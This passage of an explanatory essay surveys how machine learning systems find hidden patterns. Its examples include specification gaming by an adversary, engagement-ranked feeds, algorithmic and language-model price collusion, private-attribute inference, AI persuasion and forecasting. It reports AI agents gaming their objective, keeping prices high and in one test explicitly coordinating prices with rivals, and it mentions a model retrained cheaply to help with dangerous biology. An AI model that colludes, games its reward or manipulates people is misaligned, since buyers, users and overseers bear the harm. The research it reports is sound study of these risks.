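Thompson's circuit remains partly unexplained, but it did its intended job. Only one of these systems gamed its objective using a pattern that researchers never worked out, in a small case that Dharna and colleagues report. A team trained two simulated robots and an adversary, a program that disturbed their movements. The adversary's reward was the difference between the two robots' scores, which was supposed to make it find challenges that one robot could handle and the other still had to learn. Instead, it appeared to tell the robots apart and disturbed one much more than the other. The researchers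 suspected that it did so by detecting differences in how the robots had learned to move, but they didn't establish the full mechanism.

This record can't show that such cases are rare, because people report the cases they understand. A boat on fire is easy to notice, but if a program raised its score through a pattern that looked like good work, its designers would probably record a success. Researchers caught most of the cheats above by comparing the score with other evidence, such as an oscilloscope reading, a recording of the game or a test on new data. That works only if other evidence is available and someone thinks to check it.

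The cases show that a search can go badly wrong through an ordinary loophole that people could understand but don't notice in time.

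## If the machine does what its owner wants, who benefits?

When a search exploited a flaw in its score, the people who ran it usually lost out. OpenAI's researchers, for example, wanted a boat that finished the race and got one that drove in circles. But a system can also do exactly what its owner wants and leave other people worse off, in which case the owner has little reason to change it.

### What a feed selects

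A social media company that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of reaction, such as a retweet, a reply or a pause of at least two minutes. In the company's tests, people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a list of the latest posts from accounts they followed.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether users also got what they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it, how angry or happy its author seemed, and, if it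 was political, how it made them feel about the other side.

Overall, people liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the ranked political tweets less than the recent political ones, by 0.18. The ranked political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75. If anger ratings followed a bell curve, a ranked political tweet would be angrier than a recent one about 70% of the time. The ranking also favoured tweets that attacked political opponents, and the tweets it selected left readers thinking worse of those opponents.

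So the company got users to spend more time on its site, while the users got political tweets they liked less. They could see every tweet and could switch to the plain list, but they couldn't tell which predicted reaction had led the site to show them a particular tweet. Newspaper editors have long known that outrage holds attention, but the machine makes a separate prediction for each reader and each tweet.

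Milli's team also re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. The share of tweets hostile to the reader's opponents stayed about the same. So a feed that gave readers exactly what they asked for might still be bad for the people they dislike.

The study covers one moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Guess and colleagues, who changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram for up to three months, found no significant effect on how people felt about the opposing party. The harm that Milli's team measured was small and may not last. (Twitter's ranking only chose among existing tweets, so these results don't cover machines that write persuasive messages themselves.)

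### How two programs keep a price high

Competition law mostly targets sellers who agree on a price, and it has more trouble with those who never speak but keep prices high by watching each other.

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each earns 100 a day if both charge a high price and 60 if both charge a low one. A station that undercuts its rival earns 140 that day, but the rival then charges the low price for five days, so both earn 60. If the station values each day's money at a fraction δ of the previous day's, those five days cost it

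40 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + δ⁴ + δ⁵)

When δ is 0.95, the cost is about 172, more than the extra 40 it earned by undercutting, so it keeps its price high. When δ is 0.35, the cost is only about 21, so undercutting pays.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that simple programs can learn this logic by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. A situation *s* was the pair of prices that two simulated sellers had just charged, and an action *a* was the next price. With 15 possible prices, each table had 15 × 15 × 15, or 3,375, cells. After earning a profit π, a program corrected one cell:

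new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × best *Q* in the next situation]

α sets how fast the program learns. The last term makes the table's values reflect how the rival will respond. The programs tried prices at random at first and then relied more and more on their tables.

Calvano's team measured the result as

(profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

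so that 0 means full competition and 1 means the sellers do as well as a single monopolist. The programs reached between 0.7 and 0.9, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. To see what held the price up, the team forced one program to cut its price. The other punished it with lower prices for a while, and then both gradually went back up. When the team lowered δ to 0.35, the score fell from over 0.8 to 0.16, as the example of the petrol stations would suggest.

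The researchers could read every cell of the tables, so they knew what each program would do in any situation. They still found the strategies hard to describe, because each covers 225 situations and the strategies varied a lot between runs.

With typical settings, the programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is 97 years at one price change an hour, though prices began to rise much earlier. Many economists doubted that anyone would use such a program in a real shop.

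### Language models learn faster

Language models don't need that much practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 rounds. They told each copy in everyday language to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or saying that its rival was a machine. Prices rose above the competitive level in the same kind of market that Calvano's team had used. When the instructions repeated that the model shouldn't undermine profits, the sellers together earned nearly as much as a monopolist. When the instructions instead pointed out that lower prices usually sell more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

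The models wrote down plans between rounds, and some plans included warnings against starting a price war. To test whether these warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier round and replaced a model's plan with such a warning. The model then charged substantially more. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they report that the main results also hold for the newer GPT-5.2.

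In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether high prices would survive when the sellers differed. They used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and made some sellers patient and others short-sighted by telling them how far ahead to plan.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
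| One with more data on past prices, one with less | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

Most differences between sellers therefore lowered prices, as did having four or five sellers. But a gap in ability between the models barely helped buyers, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

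The newest results show that the prices language models charge depend heavily on how the models are set up. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market, in which customers buy only from the cheapest seller and most ordinary learning programs end up charging little more than cost. Language models that saw the full record of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round kept prices high when they played each other. Models that saw only summaries of their own profits, and periodically issued a set of probabilities for different prices, drifted towards cost. When the researchers mixed the two kinds, one model would hold a high price while the other learned to sell just below it. The first would then briefly cut its price to win customers before raising it again. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor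 who examines only the model and its instructions could miss what determines the price.

Language models have also coordinated prices explicitly, which would be ordinary price-fixing if human managers did it. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a simulated business test by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked."

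In a study of simulated stock markets, trading bots stuck to cautious trades even when bolder ones looked more profitable, and all of them made more money in the long run. None of them needed much insight to do this, and the researchers called it "artificial stupidity", according to Fortune (2025).

### Prices outside the laboratory

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had bought it from sudden changes in how they set prices. To separate the software's effect from local conditions, they used adoption decisions by the brands' headquarters.

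Margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two or three stations shared a market, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. In an earlier working paper, Assad put the rise at 9% in markets with competition and 28% in two-station markets where both had adopted it. If margins rose because the software judged demand better, stations with no rivals should have gained too. The results fit weaker competition much better, but they can't show whether the programs learned to punish price cuts or people set them up to do so.

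Other evidence is more reassuring. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people could choose whether to use a pricing program that colludes with copies of itself. Many of them overrode or undercut it, fewer used it as they gained experience, and prices fell. According to PYMNTS's *AI Pricing Isn’t the Enemy Consumers Think It Is*, Ron Berman and Hangcheng Zhao used data from nearly 2,400 Amazon product searches and found that pricing programs lower prices in many competitive markets. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that most automated price tracking is normal, since firms can't compete on price without knowing what their rivals charge.

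The economist Alexander MacKay told Gelman (2026), in *What's 'algorithmic coercion'*, that advanced pricing programs could leave buyers worse off than open collusion would, but he hadn't studied which companies use them this way. The Competition and Markets Authority's *AI and collusion* (2026) acknowledges that the field has reached no overall consensus.

When the programs do keep prices up, sellers gain and buyers lose. A driver can't tell from the price on the sign what it would have been if the stations were competing harder. She would notice if one station charged far more than its neighbour, but not if both charged too much.

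### Guesses about the writer

People also give away information in what they write. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) found in *Beyond Memorization* that language models could infer a person's age, location and occupation from indirect clues in their writing, at a scale that had not been possible before.

Weak clues can be enough to reveal where someone lives when they are combined. Suppose one in 500 users of a forum lives in a certain city, and a woman's posts contain three clues (a bus route, a local word, a remark about the weather), each 20 times as common among people who live there. One clue raises the chance that she lives there from 0.2% to about 4%. If the clues are independent, all three multiply the odds by 8,000, and the chance is about 94%. With only two clues, it is still about 44%. The woman might have thought carefully about each post and revealed nothing important in any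 one of them.

This helps explain why hiding names and places doesn't protect people well. Staab and colleagues found that neither anonymising the text nor training models to refuse harmful requests was an effective defence. They also explored chatbots that draw out personal details through innocent-looking questions.

Since then, models have gained memory and started acting as agents, which creates another way to leak information. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues, who recovered private information from an agent's memory just by querying it, and Pan and colleagues, who examined how an agent's learned skills can retain details of earlier conversations. In both cases the system has stored the information, whereas Staab's team showed that a model can infer private information about a person without any stored record of them.

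The guess benefits whoever makes it, such as an advertiser, an insurer or a stalker, and may harm the writer. She is even less able to notice it than the driver at the petrol station, who at least sees a price. But Staab's team tested what models can infer, not how often anyone uses such inferences against people, so the extent of the harm remains unclear.

### Loopholes in human rules

An owner can also use a machine to find loopholes in the law, which are uses of a rule that its wording allows but its authors didn't intend. In *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (2021), the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted that machines would find many of them. To find them, a machine needs rules it can process, a goal, and feedback on how well it's doing. Most of social life is too vague for this, which protects it for now, but tax codes and financial markets are already close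 to being computer programs.

Schneier imagined giving a machine all the world's laws and financial data and telling it to maximise profit. It might discover for itself that shipowners save money by registering their ships in Panama. Nobody knows whether it would find dozens of loopholes that accountants have missed, or thousands. The client would pay less tax, and other people would pay more or get fewer public services. Tax officials would have the client's return, but they might not see how hundreds of separately lawful transactions fit together.

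Competition law already offers an example. As Calvano and colleagues point out, it typically targets explicit agreements, so programs that keep prices high without one can earn much of a cartel's profit, and the law can hardly reach them. In *New Technologies, Old Assumptions* (2026), David Fisher, a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, argues that US courts should close this gap by again treating tacit agreement as grounds for liability and by stopping competitors from sharing pricing tools that raise prices. But economists had described tacit collusion decades before any program learned it, so the pricing experiments show that machines can find a known loophole without being told to look for it, but not yet that they can find new ones.

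Schneier expects defenders to win in the long run, because lawmakers could run the same search on a draft law and repair it before it passes. But this wouldn't fix the laws already in force. If a machine found 1,000 loopholes in a tax code and a parliament closed 50 a year, the last would stay open for 20 years. Some might stay open longer, because people who profit from them would lobby to keep them.

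### Knowledge that serves any purpose

A tax loophole usually costs each person a little. The physicist Michael Nielsen worries that an obedient machine could also find cheap ways to kill a great many people.

*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) begins with Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. The bomb's designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons but got 15, because they thought only one of its two kinds of lithium, lithium-6, would contribute. The lithium-7 also contributed, by quickly turning into tritium, which fuels fusion. The fallout killed people, though how many is disputed, and exposed more than a thousand to serious levels of radiation. In 1946, physicists had correctly concluded that such a bomb couldn't set fire to the atmosphere, and Nielsen is glad that the mistake was about lithium instead.

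Lithium-7's behaviour was a pattern in nature that brilliant people didn't find in time, though they had every reason to look for it. Nielsen relies on a more general argument for the claim that useful knowledge is dangerous. Castle Bravo doesn't show this by itself, because its designers were trying to build a weapon.

Someone who can control a process well enough to improve it can very often use the same control to make it worse. For example, researchers who learn how to make a medicine safer also learn what would make it more harmful. Nielsen concludes that a deep enough understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use", so the benefits and the threats can't be fully separated.

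Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge remains in the model. One group spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available language model to help with dangerous biology. Armies and companies will also have reasons to build versions with fewer restrictions. Nielsen compares trying to make a powerful AI safe in isolation to trying to make matches that can't start a harmful fire. If he is right, a machine that perfectly obeyed its owner would give every owner this power, whatever they intended.

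He admits the argument is a rule of thumb. Nuclear weapons, for example, depend on a chain reaction rather than on intensifying a process people already use. He also thinks logic can't answer whether deeper understanding produces more good than harm, because that depends on how the universe happens to be.

### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the worst case. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly white balls (beneficial) and grey ones (mixed), but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued invention will eventually produce such a technology, and that avoiding destruction would require the world to become much better at preventing misuse and at acting together.

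The price of the technology matters a great deal. Suppose ten governments can afford some weapon, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of using it in any year. The risk is then about 1% a year. Now suppose a million people can afford it, and each has only a one in a million chance of using it:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)¹·⁰⁰⁰·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63% a year

These numbers are invented, but they show how a weapon can become more dangerous as it gets cheaper, even if almost nobody wants to use it.

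Nielsen prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, since this changes over time. In 1900, the great powers could cause enormous destruction but couldn't threaten human survival. By 1960, they plausibly could, using a large share of the world's resources. He thinks that with biology, smaller groups could now plausibly cause destruction on a world-changing scale. He considers it very likely that superintelligent machines would find cheap "recipes for ruin", but says people's intuitions about this differ greatly with their background. Nobody has shown that such recipes exist, and a few historical near misses aren't enough to tell how many there are.

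### Cures, controls and laws

The most obvious reply is that the same understanding also supplies cures and defences. Researchers who understand how viruses enter cells have used altered viruses to deliver gene therapies, and a network that interprets heartbeats more accurately could save lives. Defences can also work without making the dangerous thing safe. Matches still burn, but by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, through better materials, alarms and inspections.

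Institutions have also contained dangerous knowledge before. After a weapons designer's remarks about simple bombs appeared in a book, at least two people worked out plausible designs for homemade nuclear weapons. Neither could build one, because governments control the necessary material fairly well. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this is partly luck, since at least twice a single person's decision prevented a full nuclear exchange. Containment also depended on the scarcity of the material, and a recipe for ruin in Bostrom's sense would not need a scarce ingredient.

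Markets provide some safety. Deaths per airline passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years, partly because a crash is immediately and visibly expensive for the airline. Nielsen argues that markets do much worse when harm arrives late or falls on someone else, as it did with asbestos and polluted rivers. The harms from the obedient machines in this section fit that pattern fairly well. The driver who pays too much for petrol doesn't know it, and the people attacked in an angry feed aren't the ones reading it.

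Where markets fail, the law can often regulate how a pattern is used even if no one can explain the pattern. Keppo and colleagues say their experiments can't identify how language models collude, but argue that regulators don't need to know, because enforcement against human firms already targets "conduct, not cognition". Their results support the reasoning behind the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, a company whose software helps landlords set rents. That case was about sharing data, which a court can restrict without examining how a model works. Daniel Glad, an official at the same department, warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" (quoted by Fish and colleagues).

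This works best for prices, which regulators can collect and compare over many years. A law can also forbid an insurer from acting on a guess about a customer's health, but that ban is hard to enforce when the guess leaves no trace. For a weapon that could kill millions, punishing the first offender would come too late, so the law has to control materials, equipment or access beforehand.

### Whether defences can keep up

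Nielsen's strongest point is about speed. A few people can discover a new threat, but defending against it often requires a whole society to change its rules, buildings and habits. He has a good deal of faith that people can do this at the present pace of discovery, but much less that they could if machines discovered threats ten or a hundred times faster.

The average number of threats without a defence is the rate at which they appear multiplied by the time each one takes to fix. If a serious threat appears every ten years and a defence takes five, the average is half a threat, so the world is exposed about half the time. If threats appear every year, about five lack a defence at any time. Machines would speed up defence too, but perhaps only the research. If research takes one of the five years, and legislation, construction and persuading people take the other four, then even instant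 research would leave about four yearly threats without a defence.

Defence could still win, because institutions can prepare before they know the exact threat. A fire code protects a building from fires that nobody has predicted, and better ventilation would help against many airborne diseases. People also change rules much faster after a disaster, though a bad enough one might leave no chance to learn from it.

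Schneier's optimism about defence applies mainly to things people have made. A parliament can close a tax loophole by rewriting the law, but it couldn't have made lithium-7 inert. People can only guard against dangers in nature by making the harmful use harder or preparing to survive it.

Many of these defences depend on watching people, and Nielsen notes that this gives the watchers power over everyone else. A government that searched private messages for signs of a planned attack could use the same system to find its critics. He hopes cryptography can help, for example by letting inspectors check a nuclear warhead without learning its design. But he says nobody yet knows how to build surveillance that protects people without relying on the good intentions of whoever runs it.

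## How much advantage can hidden patterns give?

If someone uses a hidden pattern at everyone else's expense but gains little from it, the damage is limited. Some writers expect machines to learn so much from so little evidence that people couldn't compete. Others think the world is too noisy, and experiments too slow, for any mind to get far ahead of people with good tools. In 2025 two of these sceptics predicted that machines would gain little in forecasting and persuasion, and there is now evidence about both.

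### Learning a lot from a little

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for a large advantage in *That Alien Message* (2008), a story in which humans play the part of the machine. The stars begin to flicker, one every second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. After a month and a half, people have received about four million bits. After ten years of study, their best theory is that the bits form a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. More pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and people use them to work out the physics of the senders' universe. The senders are slow and not very bright. Humans learn their psychology, talk them into providing internet access, and trick one of them into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. This takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the senders.

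Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the evidence available to him. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.

He accepts that one bit of evidence can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But repeated halving narrows them quickly, so 20 bits are enough in principle to pick one theory out of a million, and 40 bits to pick one out of a trillion. A single uncompressed frame from a cheap webcam contains about seven million bits. Most of them are redundant because neighbouring pixels are similar, but far more than 40 remain.

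A computational physicist replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* that the passage is wrong or at least misleading. By a rough calculation, Einstein's theory and Newton's differ by no more than about one part in a billion for an apple near the Earth's surface. Over a fall of one metre, that is a nanometre, while one pixel of the webcam covers roughly a millimetre. The frames don't record a difference that small, so even a superintelligence couldn't use them to tell the theories apart.

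Yudkowsky claimed only that the machine would consider general relativity, which it might. But considering the right theory gives little advantage until there is evidence that it is right. In his story, too, two theories remain after a whole civilisation has worked for ten years, and the humans need a second picture to decide between them. The third picture forces a major revision of the winning theory. The humans also think about 60 billion times faster than the senders, so speed contributes at least as much to their victory as insight does.

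### Where nobody knows the rules

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the least understood domains, such as biology and the mind, leave the most room for surprise. People have worked out every position in noughts and crosses, so a child who knows the right replies can draw against any machine. Nobody understands a cell or a brain that completely, so nobody can say which results a better understanding would make possible.

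The heart signal that Obermeyer's team found supports this, since doctors had used the electrocardiogram for about a century without noticing it.

But a machine also starts with no knowledge of these domains. Obermeyer's network could learn from recordings that hospitals had already made, but there are no records of what happens when somebody does something nobody has done before. To find out, the machine has to experiment, and experiments on living things are slow. If it takes three years to find out whether a drug lengthens lives, a thousand trials run side by side still take three years. Five such trials, each designed from the results of the last, take 15 years even if the thinking in between takes no time.

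A cleverer experimenter might need only two trials, or might find something in the blood that predicts the result after a month. But that measurement would be a proxy, and a wide search can find options that score well only because of the proxy's errors. So the argument from poorly understood domains is a good reason to be unsure how large a machine's advantage could be, but a much weaker reason to be confident that the advantage would be enormous.

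### A thousandfold improvement for twenty days

In some systems, better measurement helps surprisingly little. Chaotic systems magnify small errors, so that two nearly identical starting points soon lead to quite different results. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. If it starts at *e*, then after *t* days it is

*e* × 2^(*t*/2)

The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some level *L*, which happens after

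2 × log₂(*L*/*e*) days

A machine that measures the starting point a thousand times more precisely divides *e* by 1,000, which adds 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days, so gaining 40 days takes measurements a million times more precise.

The real atmosphere is even harder to predict. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who founded the study of chaos, argued in 1969 that errors in small features such as gusts grow much faster than errors in large ones such as storms, so each gain in precision extends the forecast by less than the one before. Weather forecasts become random after about 15 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

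Chaos limits foresight more than it limits control. A cyclist can't predict exactly where her wheel will be in a minute, but she stays upright by making small corrections. A machine that kept observing and correcting could likewise steer a system that it can't forecast far ahead. Chaos also affects everyone equally, so even limited foresight can be valuable if rivals have less. A grain trader who could see the weather 20 days further ahead than his rivals would make a fortune, even if he knew nothing about next year.

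### Systems that no amount of data reveals

Some patterns may be out of reach for every learner. *Scientists reveal limits of AI*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes how Matthew Colbrook, a mathematician at Cambridge, and his colleagues designed systems that look ordinary but on which every learning algorithm fails. Colbrook said researchers commonly assume that learning will eventually work if they collect more data, and that this assumption is often wrong.

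Some questions can't be settled even with unlimited data. Imagine a machine that prints digits forever, and suppose you want to know whether it will ever print a 7. After a billion digits without one, you still can't be sure. If you guess "no" until a 7 appears and "yes" afterwards, your guess will at some point become right and stay right, but you may never know that it has. If you want to know whether the machine will print infinitely many 7s, no rule for revising your guess will settle on the right answer for every possible sequence.

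Colbrook's team similarly ranks problems by how many layers of learning they require. For the hardest problems, no algorithm has more than a 50% chance of being right, even with infinite data.

This proves that such systems exist, but the team built theirs to be unlearnable, and the result doesn't show that such systems are common or that markets, diseases or people's moods are among them. The team also found that AI can forecast chaotic systems accurately over short periods. For solvable problems, they wrote an algorithm that gives a margin of error with its answers. Running on a laptop, it found hidden patterns in more than 40 years of Arctic sea ice records.

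Such theorems also don't show how far machines can get ahead of people, because people can't learn these systems either. A limit on both people and machines keeps a machine's lead small only where people are already close to that limit.

### The prediction that people are near the limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people often perform close to the limit of what is possible. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. Machines win easily at chess because people are slow, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real tasks to be like that. Many tasks, they write, have a high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the events themselves, and human performance is "essentially near that limit".

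A short calculation shows why this might be so. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know today, a candidate has a chance *p* of winning an election, and a forecaster says *q*. If we score her by the squared difference from the result, her average penalty is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²

Only the second part comes from her own error. If *p* is 0.7 and she says 0.6, her penalty is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. A perfect forecaster would still get 0.21, so even unlimited intelligence would improve her score by less than 5%.

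The phrase "everything anyone could know" is the weak point, because the randomness that remains depends on how much information a forecaster can collect and use. A machine that had read every local newspaper might have good grounds for a 90% forecast where the best-informed person could justify only 70%.

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions from their view. They predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and thought this especially likely when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They admitted that the predictions need some care, because it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

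### Persuasion

A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against expert human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They registered their plans in advance and ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the shift towards the persuader's side compared with the control group.

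| Persuader | People | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI (six models) | none | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still beat them by 4.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.1 to 6.1. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. This reduced the AI's lead but did not eliminate it. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average.

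In the fourth experiment, 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after their conversations. Compared with a control group that had chatted about something unrelated, participants gave about 21p more if the AI had tried to persuade them to donate, and about 7p more if they had talked to professional canvassers.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared for both.

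None of this strictly refutes Narayanan and Kapoor. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and the two had already said that an earlier test, in which people donated a £20 bonus to charity, didn't show that AI could talk anyone into something dangerous. Giving away £1 is even weaker evidence. The human persuaders also worked alone and couldn't paste in prepared text, while Narayanan and Kapoor were most confident in their prediction about teams with tools. For a decisive test, researchers would have to try to persuade people to harm themselves, which an ethics committee would be unlikely to allow.

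The evidence weakens their reasoning more than their prediction. They expected human persuaders to be near the limit of what is possible, but on ordinary political questions discussed by text, the best human persuaders available were clearly some distance below it.

### Forecasting

The forecasting platform Metaculus holds a seasonal Cup in which people and programs predict events such as the price of oil or the spread of an outbreak. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, Hindustan Times reported. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in July, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that forecasters on the site had put the chance of an AI win at 15%. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on the winning program, which beat entries from four startups.

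A Cup has only about 50 questions, so luck matters a lot, and the people who enter aren't necessarily the best in the world. Metaculus made a more careful comparison in spring 2026. It combined the forecasts of ten professionals into one team and those of leading bots into another, then scored both on 99 questions. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well. The bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals won by a margin that could easily be luck. The bots had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. But as individuals, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot.

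In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute had compared the newest models with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. The benchmark also gives forecasters the current market price on some questions. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters, human or machine, had beaten that price after allowing for the number of tests. A program could therefore do respectably on those questions by copying the price.

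The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* counts the forecasting and persuasion predictions among claims that are "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". The forecasting prediction may soon be falsified, but it is too early to say that it has been. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, so they would expect a statistical tie. Alexander, who disagrees with them about most things, wrote in July that he had found no decisive refutation of this prediction. He expects the answer to be clear within two years. If the bots level off at the level of the best human forecasters, the sceptics were probably right about the limit, but so far the bots have improved quickly and show no sign of levelling off.

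The contests also leave out the forecasts that would give the most power. Someone who wants to change the world needs to know what will happen if she does one thing instead of another. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when researchers tested it about a year earlier. Experts told him that AI was probably still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

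### Hidden patterns or hard work?

These results would support the worry about hidden patterns more strongly if the machines had won by using something people can't grasp. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this for persuasion by making the AI wait about as long as a debater and keep its messages about as short. Normally it wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6 points.

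When messages were shorter, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups of people and AIs, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Accuracy hardly seemed to matter, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

The AI won by making a large number of arguments, each of which a person could read and understand. It seems to have found no hidden way to persuade people, since a coached debater writing at the same pace was just as persuasive. The experiment can't rule out a subtler skill in choosing which facts to use, but any such skill wasn't enough to beat the debaters at equal length.

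Forecasting looks similar. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, and that its main advantages are speed and capacity. In half an hour it can do research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses by Metaculus, found that successful bots tend to use the strongest models, search several sources and average several forecasts. They also benefit from a routine correction for misplaced confidence. A team of people could do most of this with enough time.

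Finance is the most likely exception. It produces huge amounts of data, and Alexander suspects that AI has a special advantage there. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, doubling his money about every two weeks. Returns like that may not require much insight. If the market puts a candidate's chance at 60% and it is really 70%, a ticket that pays $1 if the candidate wins costs 60 cents but is worth 70 cents on average, a gain of 17%. A program can look for such mistakes in hundreds of markets every week. But the founder told Alexander that he couldn't do it again, because his program had already made the easy profits and others with similar programs were competing for the rest.

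Rivals with the same tools shrink the advantage, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Human performance is improving too: the Metaculus review cites a study of 991 people in which an AI assistant made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. People without such tools fall behind. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Veniamin Veselovsky, Preseen's other founder, expects AI to dominate consumer prediction markets soon, and ordinary investors may then be unable to profit from them.

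An ordinary advantage can become a large one if a machine uses it often enough. The canvassers in the persuasion study had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. A company that ran a million AI conversations would match 100 such careers, perhaps in a day. Hackenburg's team think reach may matter more than skill for mass persuasion, and reach depends on getting people to talk to the machine. They also point out that even if both sides in a campaign rent the same model, its maker can tilt the result by deciding which positions it will argue for.

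People on the receiving end may be unable to keep up with even ordinary patterns. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, and nobody can check facts at that rate.

### Strength without catastrophe

Suppose the sceptics are wrong and machines become far stronger than people. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson argues that this wouldn't be enough to cause disaster, even if the machines cared nothing for human welfare. Thompson starts with a machine whose goal is to make paperclips and which needs zinc that belongs to people. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and if it steals, people can punish it or do nothing.

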